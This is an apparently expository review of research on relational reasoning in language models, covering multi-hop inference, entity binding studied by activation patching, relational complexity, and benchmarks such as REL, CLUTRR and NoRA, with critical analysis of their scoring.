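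Shaki and colleagues got better results with symmetry. With the minimal data, Llama scored 75 percent on reversed equalities, where guessing would give 50 percent. They therefore attribute the reversal failure to the ambiguity of "is", which can mean "equals" or introduce a description. But their questions named both symbols and asked for a yes or no, whereas Berglund and colleagues' model had to produce the missing name. The ambiguity also doesn't explain why GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Cruise when asked for her son.

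### Which relations generalise?

The forum post *Which Relations Can Be Generalized Implicitly?* compared a wider range of relations. In the first part, Bostock trained transformers on twelve operations that, like addition, combine two elements into a third, so each is a relation of arity 3. The training data included some of the results, and the models had to infer the others.

| Type of operation | Examples | Original result |
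|---|---|---|
| Groups in which order does not matter | Addition modulo 97; products of two and of three smaller cyclic groups | Generalised quickly |
| Groups in which order matters | Rearrangements of five objects; symmetries of a 48-sided polygon; a matrix group | Generalised slowly |
| Infinite groups cut off at a finite size | Free groups on two and three elements; a braid group | Did not generalise |
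| Monoids, which need not have inverses | Maps on five elements; a set of matrices; the "rook monoid" | Mixed |

Bostock later added a correction saying that truncating the infinite groups had greatly reduced the number of training examples per element. With a comparable amount of data, networks could generalise on some of these groups, and a single-layer network learned the free group on two elements. The original ranking therefore reflects the amount of data as well as the type of relation, and is weak evidence that any of these operations is unlearnable.

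The second part, which Bostock still stands by, used a matching game with eight sets, each containing one item from each of six categories, such as animals, colours and gemstones. Bostock fine-tuned Pythia 70M, a small language model, on sentences such as "the animal cat is matched with the colour blue". The training data covered some of the links from one category to another, and the test covered the rest. For example, the model might learn which colour goes with each animal and which gemstone goes with each colour, and then have to name the gemstone that goes with each animal.

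Six categories allow 30 such links. With 6 links in training, the model did not generalise. With 12, it got some of the untrained links right, and with 24 it generalised well. A small model trained from random parameters behaved similarly. As it improved, a linear classifier could more accurately predict which set an item belonged to from the model's internal state.

This offers a way around the two-hop problem. The model can learn that the cat belongs to set 2 and then look up the gemstone in set 2, instead of going from the cat to blue and from blue to the gemstone. Nothing similar works for "father's father", because a man, his father and his grandfather do not share a label that identifies all three. Bostock conjectures that a transformer can learn a relation without written steps if a fairly small set of rules always gives the answer in a limited number of steps. The evidence for this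 comes from a small model, with three repetitions per setting.

The matching game and Shaki and colleagues' equality task both depend on recognising that things belong to the same group, but models clearly succeeded only in the matching game. One difference is that Shaki and colleagues trained only embeddings. They also used fewer links per symbol. In their basic chain, each symbol equalled at most two neighbours, while in the matching game with 24 links, each item appeared in about eight kinds of statement. The type of relation may therefore determine whether a shortcut exists, while the number and variety of facts may determine whether a model finds it.

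### Facts that appear together

For chains without a shortcut, putting the facts in the same document helps. When Balesni and colleagues put both facts of each trio in one training document, Llama answered some of the two-hop questions that it had failed when the facts were in separate documents. Unrelated text between the facts could reduce its accuracy, but the correct answers remained more probable than chance. This may not be inference, because a model trained on documents that contain both "Russ" and "Showing" can learn to associate them directly, without using Hay.

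An example in the prompt can also supply a missing connection. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, trained small transformers on fragments of longer chains, such as "A = 100, B = 101" from a chain in which B is always A + 1. They mixed the fragments with irrelevant letters, and no training text contained a complete chain. Without an example in the prompt, the models almost never produced a whole chain, although they computed each value correctly when given the steps before it. One worked example with different numbers sharply raised their success rate. The models needed at least two layers with two attention heads each, and fragments at least 0.3 times as long as the full chain. They wrote out every step and copied the order of the letters from the example, so they did not have to discover which facts belonged together.

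The grudge against Bob is a chain of the difficult kind. More pages about who insulted whom and who likes whom would help a model recall each fact, but in the experiments with ordinary transformers trained from scratch, recall was not enough unless the second fact had already appeared in a two-hop example. It is unclear how many such examples the web provides. A biography may mention a man's wife and then say where she was born, but it will usually give her name, and sentences that named the person in the middle did not help Karmim and colleagues' models. Balesni and colleagues' documents also named that person but did help Llama, a much larger model already trained on a great deal of ordinary text.

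## How does a model keep track of who did what to whom in a long text?

When the prompt contains all the facts, a model doesn't have to recall them, but it still has to keep them apart. Consider a passage with two insults and two friendships:

Bob insulted Joe. Ann insulted Carl. Sue likes Joe. Dan likes Carl.

Under the revenge rule, Sue goes after Bob and Dan goes after Ann. If the last two sentences were "Sue likes Carl. Dan likes Joe", the targets would switch, even though the same people would still give insults, receive them and like somebody. A model that recorded only each person's role could not distinguish the two passages. The model must also record who insults whom and who likes whom, which is called the binding problem.

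A transformer must store who did what to whom in the states it keeps for its tokens, because it has no separate table for recording this. Researchers look for this information by patching, which means running the model on two texts, copying a chosen state from one run into the other, and seeing how the answer changes. If the answer changes as predicted, the state contained the information and the model was using it.

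### Matching tags

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city, and then ask where Bob lives. They proposed that the model adds one vector to the state of each name and a matching vector to the state of its country:

state of the k-th name ≈ f(name) + b(k)

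state of the k-th country ≈ g(country) + c(k)

Here f and g represent the words themselves. The binding vectors b(k) and c(k) act as tags that depend only on whether the pair comes first, second and so on. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches his.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples. They used this difference to swap the tags on the two countries in LLaMA, a Meta model with 30 billion parameters. Accuracy, measured against the original text, dropped from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent because the model now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the tags on the two names had the same effect. Swapping both sets of tags restored accuracy to at least 97 percent, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

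The tags also worked in texts other than the ones they came from. In a task with three people and three countries, tags taken from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71 percent accuracy, and tags from short biographies gave 47 percent. Guessing would give 33 percent. The swaps were more effective in larger models. But Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

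These texts are easier than the revenge passage because each link joins a person and a country, and only the person can live in the country. A shared tag is therefore enough to show who lives where. In the revenge passage, Bob and Joe are both people, so a tag that only placed them in the same insult would not show who insulted whom. Joe also needs a second link, to Sue.

### Looking back

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines a three-place relation (who filled which container with what). In each story, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. The main experiments used Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters.

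The model seems to number the characters, containers and drinks in order of appearance. At each drink's token, it stores the numbers of the character and container that go with that drink. When a question mentions a character and a container, attention finds the token where both numbers match and retrieves the drink's number. The model then uses that number to look up the word for the drink. Prakash and colleagues call each of these two look-ups a lookback.

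The best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers copied the state of the last token from one story into another. In the story they copied from, the right answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. In the story they copied into, the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the right answer was coffee. Copying the state after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At that stage the state must have represented "the first drink", and the model had not yet retrieved the word.

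Some stories also stated whether one character could see the other. If Bob can see Carla, he knows what she put in her cup. Like the revenge rule, this connects Bob to the drink through Carla. The researchers took a story in which Bob could not see her and copied in the model's states from a story in which he could. Copying the states for the sentence about who could see whom changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only in layers 10 to 23. Copying the states for the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between those layers, the researchers had to copy both, which suggests that another lookback connects them there. They could not establish exactly what this lookback retrieves because the stories had only two characters.

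Tracking entities by their order in a list becomes less reliable as the list gets longer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters lists like "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". They found that a model can answer "What does Tim love?" in three ways. It can look up the fourth clause (the positional mechanism), find the clause that contains "Tim" (lexical), or follow a pointer to "tea" that it created when it read that word (reflexive).

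To distinguish these mechanisms, the researchers rearranged the list and asked about Ann, who now came second and loved pie. They copied the last token's state from this run into the original run. The positional mechanism should produce "jam", the second item in the original list, while the lexical mechanism should produce "ale" and the reflexive one "pie".

In a list of 20 clauses, the positional mechanism determined the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, it explained only about 20 percent of the model's behaviour, and many other answers came from neighbouring clauses. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms, which are more precise, partly compensated. For Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, a formula combining all three mechanisms matched the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula based on position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating all answers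 as equally likely.

The model needs the reflexive mechanism because tokens cannot attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the state at "Tim" cannot contain "tea", so the model cannot answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name with "tea" stored beside it. The same problem arises with "Who insulted Joe?" when the text says "Bob insulted Joe".

### How training produces binding

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer from scratch and studied how it learned to bind variables to values. Each training program had lines such as "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", followed by a request for the value of w. Finding the value meant following a chain of one to four steps, and the program also contained lines that didn't affect the answer.

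Accuracy was about 12 percent for the first 800 training steps, roughly what guessing would give. It then jumped to 56 percent, because the model had learned to answer with the number in the first or second line, where long chains tended to begin. Accuracy began rising again after about 14,000 steps and eventually exceeded 99.9 percent on unseen programs.

Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and copied the resulting states into a run on the original program. In the fully trained model, this showed the number moving along the chain from line to line, mainly in layers 6 to 9. They also found separate parts of the state for numbers and variable names. Swapping only the number part changed the answer as predicted in 92 percent of tests, and swapping only the name part did so in 87 percent.

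Even after learning the general method, the model usually still used the shortcut when the answer was in the first line, sending the answer straight to the end of the program. Training favored the general method only because the shortcut gave the wrong answer in almost half the programs. Ordinary text may favor the general method less. If a story mentions only one insult, a model can predict the target of revenge without binding anything.

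Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, gave a four-layer transformer facts that each related three symbols (relations of arity 3), such as "kc = f". The symbols changed meaning from one text to the next, so the model could not learn the answers in advance. With 50 facts in the prompt, it was always right when the prompt already contained the fact it had to complete, and right 98 percent of the time when the prompt contained the same pair in the opposite order. One attention head did most of the copying from these earlier facts. Patching its output into a prompt without the needed fact raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91 on average. When the model had to combine several facts, accuracy was only 60 percent.

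### From two stated relations to a third

The revenge rule also requires a model to link relations, because Joe connects Bob to Sue. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) studied how 11 open models, with about 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, represent such links in 14 settings, including family trees, age comparisons and biological interactions. Every prompt stated two relations among three entities, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", and some questions were about relations the prompt did not state. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters answered reliably in most settings, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

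Qin and colleagues then combined states from different runs into "mosaics". In one, they replaced the state at Beth's first mention with Eve's state from "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona". The model named Alice as Eve's mother, and treated Carol as Eve's daughter and Alice's granddaughter. If Eve's state had contained "daughter of Daisy", the model would have named Daisy instead. The state apparently combines a name with a role in the overall structure, and does not include the names of relatives.

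The model combines the name and the role by addition, as in Feng and Steinhardt's formula. Qin and colleagues measured how a name's state changed when the name moved from the first role to the last. When they added this difference to Alice's state and subtracted it from Carol's, the model answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped roles.

They also tested whether a model infers that Carol is Alice's granddaughter as it reads, or only when a question requires it. They ran the model on a second text, "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", which would make Carol Alice's sister, and copied the internal states for "has daughter Carol" into the original run. If those states had included Carol's relation to Alice, the model would have answered that Carol was Alice's sister. It generally still answered that she was Alice's granddaughter, so the models seem to store the two links separately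 and combine them when asked. In some cases, mostly family trees, the answers shifted towards the second text, so some models sometimes infer part of the relation while reading.

In a last experiment, the researchers replaced a few of the values the model had stored at Alice's name with values from Daisy's. The model then named Daisy as Beth's mother but still named Beth as Alice's daughter, contradicting itself. The two directions of a relation therefore depend on partly separate information even when the fact is in the prompt, although the large models normally got both right.

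All these prompts were short, with only three entities and each relation stated outright. The models had also already learned what "daughter" implies. Binding gives a model the facts a rule applies to, but the model still has to learn the rule.

### Do longer chains use more layers?

If a model combines links only when asked, longer chains should need more layers. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* with family stories containing chains of 2 to 10 links. In one two-link story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The story ends with "Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model has to supply "daughter". The pretrained models had 120 million to 14 billion parameters.

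Curth and colleagues converted the last token's state into a prediction after every layer, as if that layer were the final one. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, correct answers first appeared several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most of the smaller models showed little difference and had poor accuracy on chains of any length.

The researchers also changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and patched in the model's states from the original story to trace where the information went. In longer stories, the information spread to later tokens in earlier layers. It also reached the last token earlier on average, but the second pattern disappeared in stories with a wider mix of relations. Curth and colleagues describe the evidence from pretrained models as limited.

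A fixed number of layers seems to limit how far a model can follow a chain without writing out the steps. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, with written reasoning switched off. Each prompt contained a chain of facts about invented names, mixed with 16 other chains that used the same relations. All three models were at least 94 percent accurate up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi scored 29 percent and the other two were at chance. When the models had to recall the facts from training, they scored 37 to 64 percent at two hops, although they could recall each fact on its own.

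The kind of question also matters. On artificial networks of points, the same models correctly named a neighbour of a given point 99 to 100 percent of the time, but a point two steps away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. Two-step questions may be harder here because they leave the route open, whereas each question in the other test specified the relation to follow at every step.

### Moving the facts apart

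Distance in the text is separate from arity and the number of hops. A greater distance doesn't necessarily require more layers, because attention can reach a token 10,000 places back as directly as one 10 places back. But a longer text has more tokens competing for attention.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler such as "this is a known fact" between the clauses of their lists. With a little filler, Gemma 2 2B retrieved items in much the same way as without it. As the filler grew, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had almost disappeared from the first half of the list, except for the first clause.

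*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) separated distance from position. It placed the two documents needed for an answer between one and five documents apart, within the same part of the prompt:

| Change to the two documents | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| One to five documents apart, same part of the prompt | Typically within 3 percent |
| Both near the beginning (Ministral 8B) | 29.7 percent |
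| Both in the middle (Ministral 8B) | 18.7 percent |
| One near the beginning, one in the middle (Ministral 8B) | 21.5 percent |

The score for the split arrangement is below 24.2 percent, the average of the other two, so the chain seems to depend most on whichever fact is harder to find.

In contrast, Baker and colleagues found in 2024 that accuracy fell as irrelevant documents pushed the relevant facts further apart, according to the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026). Both findings could be right, because five documents is a short distance, and wider spacing can also move one of the facts into a part of the prompt where the model is less likely to find it.

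Tests with books come closer to the case of the insult in chapter one and the affection in chapter nine. *NovelHopQA* (2025) tested seven models on 4,000 questions about passages of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens from novels. Accuracy fell with more hops and with longer passages. Longer passages also contain more characters and events, so the test does not isolate the effect of distance. Another test takes three facts about an object that people carry from place to place and scatters them through up to 128,000 tokens of unrelated book text. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) notes that even frontier models have not mastered this test.

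Newer models can take in a whole book at once. The usual alternative is a search program that gives the model only the passages most similar to the question. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, found that such a search retrieves one relevant passage far more reliably than all of them, a serious drawback when a question depends on two separate facts. They also tested models on texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters, the longest of which exceed most novels. In one test, they inserted two related facts at random places among unrelated ones. At 10,000 characters, every frontier model found and combined the two facts at least 98 percent of the time, so any errors in longer versions would come from the length, not the question.

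Some of the questions shared no important words with the text. To answer "Which character cannot eat Brandade?", a model had to find the sentence in which Stuart mentions being vegan and know that brandade contains fish. Such questions are a useful test for relational rules, because a novel may describe Bob insulting Joe without ever using the word "insult".

Banerjee and colleagues also required models to list the lines that supported each answer. When two lines were relevant, models sometimes answered correctly but listed only one. The second line often stated something the model could have known from training, so the model may not have needed to read that line. When the text contradicted general knowledge, models more often gave correct answers without listing the right lines. A correct answer about a long text is therefore weak evidence that the model connected both facts, unless the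 facts are invented.

### What would explicit tokens add?

An augmenting token beside "Joe" might indicate that Bob insulted him. If a short passage says so plainly, a large model probably already has that information in its states, so the token would add little. The token could be more useful when the wording is indirect, or in a crowded or very long text, where the model's own tags become less distinct. The patching experiments used sentences that named the relation, so they don't show whether a model stores the same link when it reads "Bob called his flatmate a fraud."

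A token could also hold information that must be inferred from two facts, such as that somebody likes the person Bob insulted. Pretrained models mostly don't make such inferences until a question requires them, but training can change this. Curth and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family stories, and the models began to combine relations before reaching the final sentence. Models in which all parameters changed did this most, but they also lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. Models with only small changes to their attention layers kept their language ability and handled chains of 11 to 15 hops without losing accuracy, though those longer stories may have contained shortcuts.

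Those models could work out relations in advance because every story ended with the same kind of question. A novel allows far too many questions for a model to do this for every implied relation. Added tokens would state some of these relations beforehand, but only the ones a designer had chosen. They would also have to preserve the pairings, which Valiant's recoding does not always do.

Explicit tokens may help most early in training. Wu and colleagues' model relied on a shortcut for thousands of steps before it learned to bind, and until then it could not have learned a rule that depends on binding. Text that states the pairings might let a model start learning such rules sooner, even if a fully trained model no longer needs the pairings stated.

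## Do models fail as more entities must be considered together?

In the binding experiments, a model rarely had to consider more than three entities at once. If models can bind only a few entities together, they should start to fail when a rule involves more. Psychologists asked the same question about people long before large language models existed.

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, defined the complexity of a mental process as the number of interacting variables a person must represent in parallel to carry it out. They rated a whole task by its most complex step, assuming the person uses the least demanding strategy. Counting a box of peas takes many steps but has low complexity, because each step only adds one to the count. The sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" is short but has high complexity, because a reader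 has to work out who saw, who met and who slept at the same time.

Halford and colleagues estimated from several kinds of experiment that adults can process about four variables in parallel. In one survey, they asked 30 academics and graduate students for the most complex statistical interaction they could interpret with confidence. The most common answer was a three-way interaction, which relates three factors to an outcome. People handle harder problems by breaking them into steps or by treating several variables as one. For example, a driver can read speed off a dial without thinking about distance and time.

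A relation can also be less complex than it looks. Suppose John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park and Mark played soccer at the park. Each fact involves a person, a game and a place, but the effective complexity is 2, because joining two lists, one of who played what and one of which game took place where, recovers all three facts. If Mark also played soccer at the school, joining the lists would wrongly imply that John did too, so the complexity would be 3.

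Halford and colleagues also give a complexity rating of 3 to the inference that John is taller than Sue if John is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than Sue. The revenge rule similarly combines two facts that share a person to reach a conclusion about the other two people. Its complexity should therefore also be 3, however many people are in the story.

### The REL benchmark

*Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* applies this measure to language models. The researchers generated questions in algebra, biology and chemistry, rated the complexity of each type, and tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2.

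The algebra questions are based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a pattern. The prompt shows a grid or cube of numbers with one missing, but does not state the rule the numbers follow. The model chooses from eight answers, so guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

| Rule | Rated complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers in a row are equal, or increase or decrease by a fixed amount | 1 or 2 | Almost perfect on small grids, still 91% on 30 × 30 grids |
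| Every row has the same n numbers in a different order | n | About 12% for Claude and Gemini on 30 × 30 grids; GPT-5.2 dropped by nearly 40% |
| The last number is the sum of the others, some of them with a minus sign | n | 21% for GPT-5.2 on 9 × 9 grids; the others near chance |
| Each number is the sum of four earlier ones | 4 | 56–64% on small cubes, 77–87% on large ones |
| Each number is the sum of five earlier ones | 5 | 41–50% on small cubes, 53–64% on large ones |
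| Each number is the sum of its neighbours, modulo 7 | 6 | About 12% at every size |

In the main biology task, the model reads DNA sequences from many taxa (species or other groups of organisms) and a tree that shows how they are related. It has to find the distantly related taxa that share a stretch of DNA, a sign that it evolved more than once. The task's complexity rating is the number of these linked taxa. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell from 35 percent with four linked taxa to 1 percent with 25. The number of linked taxa accounted for 24 to 44 percent of the explainable variation in scores, depending on the model, which was more than prompt length, the length of the shared stretch or the distance between the taxa.

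Chemistry had three main tasks. The first, deciding whether all the molecules in a list are isomers (same formula, different structures), has a rating of 2, and the models averaged 65.7 percent. The second, finding the largest structure that all the molecules share, also has a rating of 2, but the models averaged 38.1 percent. In the third, the model sees some of the isomers of a formula and must list the rest. The rating for this task grows with the number of isomers, and the models found 26.0 percent of the missing ones. As the lists grew from five molecules to 50, accuracy on the first task rose from 56 to 71 percent, while the share of missing isomers found in the third fell from 30.0 to 21.2 percent.

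The researchers then tried to help the models. Raising the reasoning limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens improved accuracy by about 2 to 3 percentage points on two of the algebra tasks and made almost no difference in chemistry. One worked example in the prompt added 3.4 to 6.6 points in chemistry. GPT-5.4, a later model, found only 9.4 percent of the missing isomers even with access to the chemistry program RDKit. The researchers concluded that the limitation comes from the number of entities a model must consider together rather than from too few reasoning steps or examples.

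### Is the number of entities really to blame?

The steep decline in biology may largely reflect the scoring. An answer counts as correct only if it names exactly the right set of taxa, so a model that finds 24 out of 25 gets no credit. If a model judges each linked taxon correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all k right with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.77, this is 35 percent for four taxa and about 0.1 percent for 25. The reported fall to 1 percent is therefore slightly smaller than expected if accuracy per taxon stayed constant.

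This calculation is simplified, because errors are probably not independent and a model can also name taxa that do not belong. But it means the scores do not establish that binding gets worse. The researchers also read the answers and found that Gemini often identified some of the linked taxa and missed others, which suggests partial success.

The same formula roughly matches the results of another test, in which the model was prompted to find the shared stretches, check that they were consistent and then check the tree. In the table below, p is calculated from the scores with four taxa, which give 0.82 without these instructions and 0.90 with them, and the formula then predicts the remaining scores.

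| Linked taxa | Without instructions: reported | Predicted | With instructions: reported | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45% | – | 65% | – |
| 10 | 15% | 14% | 25% | 34% |
| 20 | 5% | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| 25 | 5% | 1% | 5% | 7% |

The researchers took the shrinking benefit as evidence of an intrinsic limit that step-by-step instructions cannot remove. However, the benefit would also be small at 20 and 25 taxa if the instructions helped equally with every taxon. The samples also seem to have been small, since every reported score is a multiple of 5 percent. In another test, GPT-5.2 answered 15 questions for each number of taxa, five times per question. Counting the best of the five answers raised its score with four taxa from 46.7 to 60 percent, a gain of two questions, and made little or no difference with more taxa.

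REL's ratings also differ from Halford and colleagues' definition. The isomer check gets a 2 because a model can compare each molecule's formula with the target formula, one at a time. A model can add up a row in the same way, by adding each number to a running total, but REL rates a row of 30 numbers as 30. Halford and colleagues would rate each addition as 3 because they also count the result. A model can also break up the biology task by finding the shared stretch of DNA and then checking the taxa one by one.

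Larger grids also make it harder for the model to discover the rule in the algebra questions. In the row-sum task, every column except the last has an unknown plus or minus sign. There are 4 possible combinations of signs in a 3 × 3 grid, 256 in a 9 × 9 grid and more than 500 million in a 30 × 30 grid. A solver could treat the complete rows as equations instead of trying every combination, but with 29 unknown signs the standard method takes about 8,000 multiplications, which a model could hardly write out in 16,384 tokens.

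Claude had a similar problem with the reordering rule. It often kept revisiting several possible rules until it ran out of tokens. When it settled on a rule, it usually chose the right one and then almost always found the missing number. This suggests that Claude could handle all the numbers in the row but often failed to find the rule.

Some scores do not follow the ratings. In a test with five-digit numbers, GPT-5.2 scored 91 percent on the reordering rule with nine numbers per row, but 25 percent on the sum rule with three. The second score is so low for simple sums that it may reflect how the test worked more than what the model can do. The rule about neighbours has a rating of 6, but the procedure in the paper's appendix gives each cell only four neighbours. Accuracy on it was about 12 percent, compared with up to 87 percent for the other rule that adds four numbers, perhaps because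 sums modulo 7 are harder to recognise.

In a second biology task, models must work out how several mutations in a protein affect one another. GPT-5.2 scored 77 to 83 percent with two mutations, 16 to 35 percent with three, and 40 to 47 percent with four. With five or six, it scored between 7 and 16 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A model that simply could not handle that many mutations would probably score about 25 percent, so GPT-5.2 may have misunderstood what the answer options meant.

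The test with RDKit provides little evidence about binding. RDKit can read and compare molecules, but the researchers used a separate program, Surge, to generate the full lists of isomers. They also did not report how GPT-5.4 did without RDKit. REL tested three models in full, and newer models have since replaced all of them. Its only results for later models come from this test and one other chemistry task.

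REL's best evidence for an effect of arity comes from comparing two tasks with the same format, adding four earlier numbers and adding five. Accuracy was roughly 15 to 25 points lower with five. But a fifth number also increases the number of possible rules, so the drop may not be due to arity alone. The models did better on larger cubes, which contain more examples of the rule, so finding the rule was probably part of the difficulty in both tasks.

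Some evidence also suggests that models represent larger groups internally. *Relational Rank Geometry in Transformers* (2026) compared the internal states of tokens that filled the roles of one relation with those of scrambled and random groups. In models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the real groups had a distinctive geometric pattern for relations with three, four, five and six roles. This makes a strict limit of two or three entities unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the models can reason correctly with these larger relations.

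### Longer chains

A longer chain adds steps without making any single step more complex. CLUTRR, a 2019 test about family relationships, was built on this idea. All its rules have the same form:

r₁(x, y) & r₂(y, z) ⇒ r(x, z)

For example, if Ann is Beth's mother and Beth is Carl's mother, then Ann is Carl's grandmother. A solver can keep replacing two neighbouring links with one until a single relation remains. The training examples take at most four steps and the test examples up to ten. The original version presented the facts as English stories, partly to test language models such as BERT, but some models received the relations directly. According to *Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (2024), a central finding was that models trained on short chains did poorly on longer ones even when they received the relations directly. Extracting facts from prose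 was therefore not the only problem.

Specialised systems later solved CLUTRR almost perfectly. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most successful ones rely on the fact that, in this test, a single path of relations between two people always determines the answer. Success on CLUTRR therefore shows that a system can repeat one kind of step, but not that it can choose which facts to combine.

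Language models that write out their reasoning also do much better on long chains than models that answer at once. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (2025) tested one such model, DeepSeek-R1, on large family trees, asking questions such as who someone's paternal great-aunt is. DeepSeek-R1 did far better than earlier models that didn't write out their reasoning, and the researchers identified the token limit as its main bottleneck. This limit concerns the amount of computation, since finding a great-aunt never requires a model to consider the whole tree in one step.

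### Several paths and facts off to the side

Some problems remain difficult even when each rule involves only three entities and the prompt supplies all the rules. Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025), in *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, studied problems about regions in space, using eight relations such as "touches", "partly overlaps" and "lies inside". If region A touches B from outside and B partly overlaps C, five of the eight relations are still possible between A and C. A model may therefore have to follow several paths from one region to another, work out which relations each path allows, and find the one relation that all the paths allow.

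The researchers gave OpenAI's o3-mini a table of every two-step combination, so it did not have to learn the rules. When each path had nine links, its accuracy was 90 percent with one path, 48 percent with two and 30 percent with three. On a similar task with 13 relations between periods of time, it scored 78 percent with one path, 44 percent with two and 30 percent with three. Each score is based on 50 problems.

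Additional paths also add more links, but this alone probably does not explain the decline. If a model followed each path correctly 90 percent of the time, it would get two paths right about 81 percent of the time and three about 73 percent. With several paths, the model may also have to keep a set of possible relations from each one and later compare the sets. A single path must leave only one possible relation, because every problem has one answer.

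Khalid and colleagues could not see o3-mini's full reasoning, so they examined two smaller open models. As the number of paths grew, these models found a rapidly shrinking share of them, even though they had enough tokens to continue. One even wrote less when there were more paths. The models did not search the problem completely, so they often never got to combining the results.

When Khalid and colleagues fine-tuned language models on tens of thousands of smaller problems, accuracy on larger ones improved considerably, but a different weakness appeared because the models had partly learned shortcuts. For example, two regions can be known to be identical only if every link in some path is "is identical to". In one test with two nine-link paths, a fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters got all of these cases right. It also got every case right in which the second region lay inside the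 first without touching its boundary, but none in which the first lay inside the second in the same way. Specialised systems solved these problems almost perfectly after learning the table from examples.

Das and colleagues tested another kind of difficulty with NoRA, a benchmark in which the answer may depend on someone who is not on any path between the two entities in the question. Suppose John lives in Rome, is Mary's child and goes to school with Eve. Under NoRA's rules, schoolmates are underage and underage children live with their parents, so Mary lives in Rome. The path from Mary to Rome goes through John, but one also needs the fact that he goes to school with Eve to establish that he is underage.

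Of several models trained to learn NoRA's 284 rules from examples, the best were versions of the Edge Transformer, which keeps a separate state for every pair of entities. One version scored 90 percent on new problems that, like the training problems, needed at most two facts off the path. It scored 3.7 percent on problems that needed three or more.

The scoring method also affects the results. A model may have to answer both "aunt" and "maternal aunt", and gets no credit for giving only one. On a measure that gives partial credit, the same model scored 0.50 out of 1 on the harder problems. It could still infer some relations, but it often missed the more specific ones that depended on the additional facts.

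Das and colleagues also gave o3, a larger OpenAI reasoning model, all the rules and two worked examples. On problems without ambiguous facts, o3 was nearly perfect when every fact it needed was on a path. When three of those facts were not on a path, its accuracy fell sharply, and it solved none of the problems that took seven steps. It did slightly better on some problems with more steps because it used a shortcut that was not among the rules, that a sibling's sibling is also a sibling. Every problem it solved with more than nine steps contained this pattern, so o3 needed less reasoning on these problems than the number of steps suggests.

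In these examples, the models had difficulty finding the relevant facts among the 30 to 75 in each story and using them in the right order. The rules involve at most three entities, so the failures do not suggest a limit on how many entities a model can handle in one rule. When o3 listed the rules it had used, most were relevant, but it often left out others that the answer required, especially when facts lay off the path. Both studies are from 2025, and Khalid and colleagues warned that newer models could soon make their conclusions obsolete.

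### Small problems that are still hard

In both CLUTRR and NoRA, the researchers decided in advance what would make a problem hard. *Project Auto-World* (2026) uses language models to search for hard problems. A language model writes a short program that builds a story by choosing each new fact to add. The system then tests an Edge Transformer on the resulting stories, keeps the programs that cause the most errors, and prompts the language model to improve them. In a second version, a Claude Opus 4.6 agent edits the program, runs the test and examines the results itself.

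Stories could have no more than eight entities, but both versions of the search found many on which the Edge Transformer failed. Every version of the model in one comparison failed on a problem with five entities. The answer was "grandfather", but the model first had to infer that another person was female. The number of steps and the number of stated facts off the path did not capture this difficulty. The problems found by the search scored between 0.53 and 0.90 on a scale where 0 means that the known measures completely predict which problems a model gets wrong and 1 means that they don't help predict this at all.

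More varied training helped a great deal. An Edge Transformer trained on problems from 13 sources, and then on new problems designed to make it fail, scored 86 to 87 percent on problems from four separate runs of the first kind of search and 57 percent on those found by the Claude agent. Models trained on problems from only one of those runs scored 3 or 4 percent on the agent's problems. Even a model trained on the agent's earlier problems scored only 15 percent, possibly because those problems were too similar.

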